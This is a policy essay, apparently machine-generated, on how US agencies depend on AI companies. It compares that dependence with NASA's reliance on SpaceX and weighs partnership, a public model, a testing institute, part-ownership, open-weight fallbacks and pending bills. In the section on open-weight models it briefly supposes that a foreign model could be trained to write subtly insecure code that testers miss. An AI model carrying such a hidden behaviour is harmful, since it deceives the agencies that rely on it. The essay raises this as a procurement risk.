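Having two suppliers protected NASA in 2024 but not in 2025. If NASA had hired only Boeing, it would have had no working American capsule when Starliner failed in 2024. But when Musk threatened to withdraw Dragon in 2025, Starliner was not ready to replace it, and NASA's remaining option was a few seats on Soyuz under an exchange agreement with Russia. That November, NASA reduced Boeing's order from six missions to four and made the next one cargo only. Paying for a second supplier had given NASA only a chance of a replacement, which is worth much less than a working capsule.

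A backup supplier can also fail along with the main one. Northrop Grumman's Cygnus spacecraft gave NASA an alternative to SpaceX for delivering cargo, but in 2024 and 2025 it flew on SpaceX's rockets. An agency could make a similar mistake with AI if it bought Claude through Google Cloud and kept Google's Gemini as its backup, since a failure at Google Cloud could cut off access to both.

In other ways, the AI case differs from NASA's. A new capsule takes years to design and prove safe for people, whereas several companies already sell good AI models, and an agency can test a second one for a few thousand dollars. Agencies that use AI can therefore have the working backup that NASA lacked, at least for ordinary tasks. They can also sometimes keep a copy of the model. If OpenAI withdrew from Los Alamos, o3 would still run on Venado, but NASA could not fly Dragon without SpaceX's rockets, launch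 crews and mission control.

NASA also had much more say over the technology. It set the safety requirements for Dragon, paid for much of its development and helped run the space station Dragon flew to. It still became dependent because SpaceX owned the capsules and employed the people who could fly them. An agency that pays an AI company to build a custom model could end up in the same position unless it also gets the weights and has staff who can work with them.

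However, an agency that relies on an AI model needs a supplier again much sooner than NASA does, because models become outdated faster than spacecraft. A capsule that reached the station in 2020 could still do the same job five years later.

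## Proposals for changing or accepting the dependence

A backup model protects an agency against losing one supplier, but the agency still depends on the companies as a group. Policy writers disagree about how much this dependence matters. Some want the government to keep using what the companies build. Others want it to build its own models, pay for experts who can check the companies' work, or take control of the companies. The government could combine several of these policies.

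### Using what companies build

The Trump administration has mostly chosen to partner with AI companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it set out to create "the conditions where private-sector-led innovation can flourish". It wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier model to have access to one. It also planned some protection for the government as a buyer. GSA would set up a system for choosing easily among several models, and the Pentagon would arrange priority access to private computing in an emergency.

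Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gives the fullest defence of this policy in *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026). He estimates that American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education combined. Most of the engineers who can run the largest training computers work for a few companies, on salaries no university can match. He therefore wants public institutions to "leverage rather than replicate" what the companies have.

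Kratsios adds that AI research already has plenty of capital, so the government is most useful when it directs AI towards problems that would open up whole fields. Renting the chips for one large training run would cost about $95 million, enough to pay for about 135 of the small research teams in the Genesis Mission.

Segal also supports partnership but wants it to be predictable. He warns that if the government politicises its relations with the companies or oversteps, innovation will slow and other countries will trust American technology less. After the June export controls, European lawmakers complained of a "kill switch", which suggests that he is right about trust.

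One of Kratsios's success stories shows the main risk of partnership. In 1997 a consortium of chip companies hired three Energy Department laboratories to develop a way of printing very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. By 2001 the consortium had a prototype and had filed more than 150 patents. Manufacturers now use the technique for every leading-edge chip, but a European company dominates the market for the machines. Kratsios blames policies of the time for this. Government laboratories can evidently do essential work on a technology and still end up with little control over it, unless they settle ownership and access at the start. The order that created the Genesis Mission left those terms open.

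In October 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Kratsios in the New York Times. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, disputes the interview's account of American science, in which the government pays for basic research at universities and companies turn it into products. He writes that 74% of the research and development in the government's own laboratories is "experimental development", and less than 10% is basic research. Business provides about three quarters of the country's research funding. Donovan argues that any slowdown in science is happening in a system that business already dominates.

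Neither figure weakens the case for partnership much. Most of the government's development work is military, so it is little evidence of whether a civilian agency could build a frontier model. Companies spend most of their research money on products, so their share of the total does not show who is to blame for a shortage of discoveries.

Donovan's argument about motives is stronger. Companies pay for early research mainly where it helps their business, as in AI and quantum computing. They had little reason to study the venom of the Gila monster, a desert lizard, before anyone knew it would lead to obesity drugs. Kratsios largely accepts this. He warns that basic AI research will "atrophy" unless academics get access to computing on the companies' scale. But he relies on partnerships to provide that access, and if Donovan is right, companies may not share much when they have nothing to gain.

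The other weak point is steady access, because the government itself caused the two largest interruptions of 2026. In Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios* (2026), Kratsios said that the Pentagon's reliance on a single AI vendor for classified work was "obviously not in the best interests of the department". The administration had just announced, after two months of effort, that all the other major vendors would supply models for classified systems. Having more vendors helps when the government has a dispute with one company, but it doesn't protect a laboratory if an administration changes its mind about all of them.

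### Building a public alternative

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, argues that the government should own and run part of the AI supply chain. The government would build data centres, prepare public data for training, train models in those centres and hire staff to do this work. Private companies would continue to operate alongside the public system.

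The main argument for a public model is independence. A sole supplier can raise its price, and its leaders can withhold a critical product because they disagree with the government. Even if only agencies could use a public model, it would improve the government's bargaining power because agencies could do the work themselves when companies' offers were poor. Staff who had trained a model would also be better at judging what companies offer, and they could work on problems with no commercial return.

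Sitaraman and Pascal regard the public programmes as half measures. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing and data, relies on the dominant companies to contribute much of both. The Genesis Mission has since repeated this arrangement on a larger scale, with $2.4 billion in pledged tools and credits.

They also want to regulate private AI companies like public utilities. American law once stopped railroads from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, because a railroad could favour its own coal. A similar rule could stop cloud providers from developing models. The export controls on Fable make this idea more attractive, because they followed a warning from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic. Such a rule would have kept Amazon from developing rival models.

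Another of their rules would make companies serve all customers on equal terms. It probably would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the company could have applied its two prohibitions to everyone.

### Lockwood's critique after two years

Glenn Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) answers the Vanderbilt paper almost line by line. Lockwood argues that the government could not compete with the largest AI companies and should build trust with them instead. He sometimes attacks a bigger plan than the paper proposes. For example, he describes a public supply chain that starts with silicon, whereas Sitaraman and Pascal's list of investments starts with data centres. But most of his objections apply to the smaller plan too, and evidence on several of them has emerged in 2026.

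Lockwood called training a parallel set of frontier models "really expensive, even by government standards". A single training run now looks affordable, at about $95 million, or a third of what the Energy Department offered in its main Genesis call. But the experiments that come before the run cost far more, and a laboratory would have to pay for them every year. Lockwood's description therefore probably fits the cost of staying at the frontier, though not the cost of one model.

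**Technical ability.** He wanted a government laboratory to train a trillion-parameter model to completion, rather than "for just a few steps", on one of the world's top ten supercomputers. Genesis-Science-1 will be about that size, but Arcee is training it. Argonne's Solstice should allow a real attempt from 2027.

Lockwood considered staffing the biggest obstacle. He dismissed the idea of "more affordable mission-driven staff" as nonsense in a field where companies pay so much. The problem has grown since then, as the government has lost thousands of IT workers. He also asked what would happen to an expensive public data centre when Congress failed to pass a budget. In autumn 2025, a lapse in funding shut down much of the government for 43 days.

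Sitaraman and Pascal accept that public AI would require the government to hire many new technologists, and they call this "a feature, not a bug". Their case is stronger if a contractor-run national laboratory does the work, because such laboratories have more freedom to set pay.

**Withheld service.** Lockwood could not imagine a successful technology company withholding a critical product over a political difference, and asked when a major one had ever done so. Elon Musk then threatened to withdraw SpaceX's Dragon in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic refused to supply Claude without its two restrictions. Musk backed down within hours, and Anthropic was willing to continue on the existing terms. Lockwood's prediction has narrowly held, but a careful agency can no longer dismiss the risk.

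He and his opponents both gave too little thought to the possibility that the government would cut off its own agencies. A public model would have given scientists a substitute when Trump removed Claude. But a later president could close the public model just as quickly, and Congress could stop funding it.

### Experts without a rival model

A cheaper proposal is to build government expertise without trying to match the companies' models. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an institute that would measure what AI models can do, look for security flaws, and advise on technical standards and export controls.

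The Commerce Department would sponsor the institute, and a university or non-profit would run it under a renewable agreement of up to five years. Most national laboratories work in much the same way. The department would set the research objectives, and the institute would decide how to meet them. CAISI would oversee its work.

This structure is mainly a way around federal hiring rules. According to the Federation, a new PhD at an AI company often earns twice the pay limit for most government workers, and a senior researcher earns five times the limit or more. The institute could pay more than an agency, though probably not that much. It would also let researchers publish, which many companies restrict. The Federation reports that many top industry researchers have been looking for university posts despite much lower salaries, so some might join the institute.

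The Federation suggests two sizes. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it cites the Software Engineering Institute, a similar body for the Defense Department, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million, almost nine times CAISI's. But at the $350,000 per technical employee that IFP estimated for CAISI, that budget would pay for only about 370 people and leave nothing for computing.

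The institute could build small models for experiments and test large ones that already exist, but it would not train models on the companies' scale. It could therefore warn a laboratory that a model was unreliable, but could not supply a replacement. The Federation's plan would give the institute no legal right to see an unreleased model, so it would need the companies' consent, as CAISI does. Officials could also ignore its findings, as they may have ignored CAISI's before the June export controls.

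Institutes of this kind are also slow to set up. Recent ones took about 18 months, so if the government announced one in January 2027, it would open in mid-2028. By then, the models it was designed to test might be several generations old.

Expanding CAISI would be faster, since it already has agreements with the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute also shows that a tester inside government can do respected work. The Federation, which wants both bodies, replies that CAISI would still have to follow federal pay and hiring rules. The government would need a stronger CAISI anyway to judge the quality of the proposed institute's work.

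Few people seem to oppose the government being able to evaluate AI models. Kratsios told the Milken Institute that it must be able to assess their biological and nuclear risks as well as their hacking abilities. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wants NIST to become the national centre for AI measurement and standards, according to its *A New Endless Frontier* (2026). People disagree mostly about where the experts should work and who should pay them.

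### Taking control of the companies

The government could instead leave AI development with the companies but take more control of it. Possible measures range from contract conditions to outright ownership.

| Measure | Legal route | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on contracts, data or federal land | Ordinary agreements | A company can turn down the deal |
| Compulsory reports on new models | Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 | Deciding which models to cover |
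| Priority access to a company's products | Defense Production Act | May not allow the government to demand a retrained model |
| Licences for new models | A new law | Could delay releases and favour large companies |
| Part-ownership | A new law or a negotiated deal | Gives the government a stake in a supplier's profits |
| Full ownership | A new law and fair payment | Price, and the risk that staff leave |

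Even a mild measure is hard to write. Biden's reporting rule, for example, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Even if Trump had not revoked it in January 2025, it would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced. A new rule would have to define the models it covers by what they can do, which again requires good tests.

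The best argument for more formal control is that the government already has a lot of informal control. In June it made Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. The government then kept its framework for testing new models secret. A law could replace this informal control with published rules, an appeals process and a vote in Congress. Companies might prefer a strict law to a threat whose limits they don't know.

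Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill to give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He objects to a few rich owners deciding the future of AI "with no democratic input", and argues that the companies built AI on knowledge that belongs to everyone.

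According to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*, the bill would require any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue to pay a one-time tax in shares equal to half its equity. A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5% of its value each year. Quartz (2026) reports that a seven-person commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them.

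If the fund were worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates, the annual payment would be a little over $1,000 per American, or $350 billion in total. That total is about five times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. Companies that are losing money or reinvesting all their profits pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments. Those sales would shrink the public's stake unless the commission stopped them.

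The bill would do little for a national laboratory that relies on Claude. Owning half of Anthropic would not give the laboratory Claude's weights or anyone who could retrain the model. The commission might persuade the company to offer scientists better terms. But the commission's task would be to oppose corporate decisions that harm ordinary Americans, and laboratory licences would probably not be its first concern.

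Milder forms of public ownership have support beyond the left. President Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both shown interest in giving the public a stake in AI, according to Newsday. The government set a precedent in August 2025 when it took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel.

Adam Thierer opposes all of this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He cites reports that senior officials had discussed shares or profit-sharing with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and calls such deals "soft" nationalisation. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many companies try and fail, whereas officials who co-own AI systems would have to decide in advance which companies and technical approaches to support. He would deal with problems through broad taxes or general regulations. His argument applies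 even to a small stake, because if the government owned part of OpenAI, an agency that chose Claude would reduce the government's own profits.

Supporters of public ownership can answer the worry about competence by proposing to leave the existing managers in charge. The government does this at the national laboratories, and did it in 1918 when it took over the telephone system for a year and let AT&T continue to run it. But resignations would hurt an AI company more than a telephone network, because the company could lose its lead within months if the people who know how to train the next model left.

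AI company staff might well leave if the Sanders bill passed, but money alone would not necessarily make them go. If the bill halved the value of OpenAI's average stock award, the award would still be worth $750,000, more than three times the highest federal science salary. Staff could do better by joining a start-up with less than $200 million in AI revenue, which would owe no shares until it passed that mark. Some analysts interviewed by The Center Square predicted that the bill would push AI companies to move abroad.

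The most serious objection is abuse of power, because a federal court has already found that the administration punished Anthropic for its public criticism. An administration with half the votes in every large AI company could punish critics without a designation or an export control. It might also influence what the models tell people about politics. The commission is meant to prevent this, but its independence would depend on whom the president nominated and whether he could dismiss them. Written rules on access and testing would give the government much of the control it needs for security with less risk of abuse.

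### Whether suppliers will keep competing

Some of the disagreement between these positions is factual. It concerns whether public bodies can keep pace with the companies, whether suppliers will go on competing, and whether open-weight models are good enough as a fallback. The available machines will soon be fast enough for public bodies to keep pace, but no public institution has yet come close to the frontier.

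Sitaraman and Pascal expect a few dominant companies to stop innovating and raise prices. Lockwood replied that AI was one of the most competitive races in the history of private industry, citing the many people in it who worked more than 60 hours a week. Prices in 2026 support his view. GSA's list has offers from five suppliers, three of them for less than 50 cents per agency, and price cuts have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The Pentagon also found several companies willing to replace Anthropic on classified systems, although their models may not work as well.

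This evidence is good for 2026 but weak for later years. Prices this low may depend on investors who accept losses, and a company that runs out of money may merge with a rival or stop training frontier models. A price list also doesn't show how far an agency's second choice is behind its first, which is what matters to the agency.

Competition is also weaker further down the supply chain. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Lockwood notes that AMD competes with Nvidia in chips, but that chip designers all rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. An agency with contracts for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini is well protected against a dispute with one company, but if TSMC's factories stopped, all three suppliers would soon be short of chips.

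### Whether open-weight models are good enough

The Action Plan backed open-weight models partly because many agencies have sensitive data that they cannot send to a company. But it let each developer decide whether to publish its models' weights. The government therefore cannot count on getting a new open model when it needs one, although nobody can take back the copies it already has.

In the best recent government measurement, CAISI estimated in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On that estimate, an agency that lost access to every closed model would go back to roughly what it could do the previous summer. That would inconvenience most scientists but would hardly be a disaster. The gap may have grown or shrunk since April.

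Eight months is also an average, and the differences between tasks are big. On advanced science questions, DeepSeek got 90% right and GPT-5.5 got 96%, so DeepSeek made two and a half times as many mistakes. If an AI agent had to get 20 steps right in a row, each as hard as one of these questions, GPT-5.5 would finish without a mistake about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰) and DeepSeek about 12% (0.90²⁰). Real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so the difference in practice is probably smaller. Still, an open model that answers single questions almost as well may be a much worse substitute for long projects.

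The gap was wide in hacking, even on single tasks. An agency that uses AI to find flaws in its own networks would be much worse at it if it fell back on DeepSeek, and an attacker with a better model would have the advantage.

Agencies will want an American model for sensitive work. A Chinese model on an isolated American computer can't send data to China, but its developers could have trained it to write subtly insecure code, and testers might not notice. Genesis-Science-1 and the models that Reflection AI has promised might provide an American alternative. None of them had a record of independent tests when the Energy Department chose to rely on them, so for now they are only plans for a fallback.

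### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered bills based on most of these positions, but the administration has made most of the actual changes through orders and agreements.

| Bill or proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Make the National AI Research Resource permanent | Lapsed in January 2025; House members reintroduced it that March |
| FASST bill | Authorise $12 billion over five years for AI at the Energy Department | Lapsed in January 2025 |
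| White House AI framework | Set one national AI law and build the government's capacity to test models | Sent to Congress in spring 2026 |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Give the public half of the largest AI companies | Introduced in the Senate on 18 June 2026 |

The CREATE AI Act would not necessarily create a fully public option. Sitaraman and Pascal criticize the 2023 version for not making clear whether the government or private companies would provide the computers. Kratsios said in May that he hoped Congress would pass the White House framework in 2026, but acknowledged that passing anything there is hard.

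Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Commerce Department could set up the Federation's institute without a new law, because existing purchasing rules allow it. The department would have to publish three notices over 90 days, show that no existing institution could do the work, and find an organisation to run the institute. Congress would still have to fund it each year.
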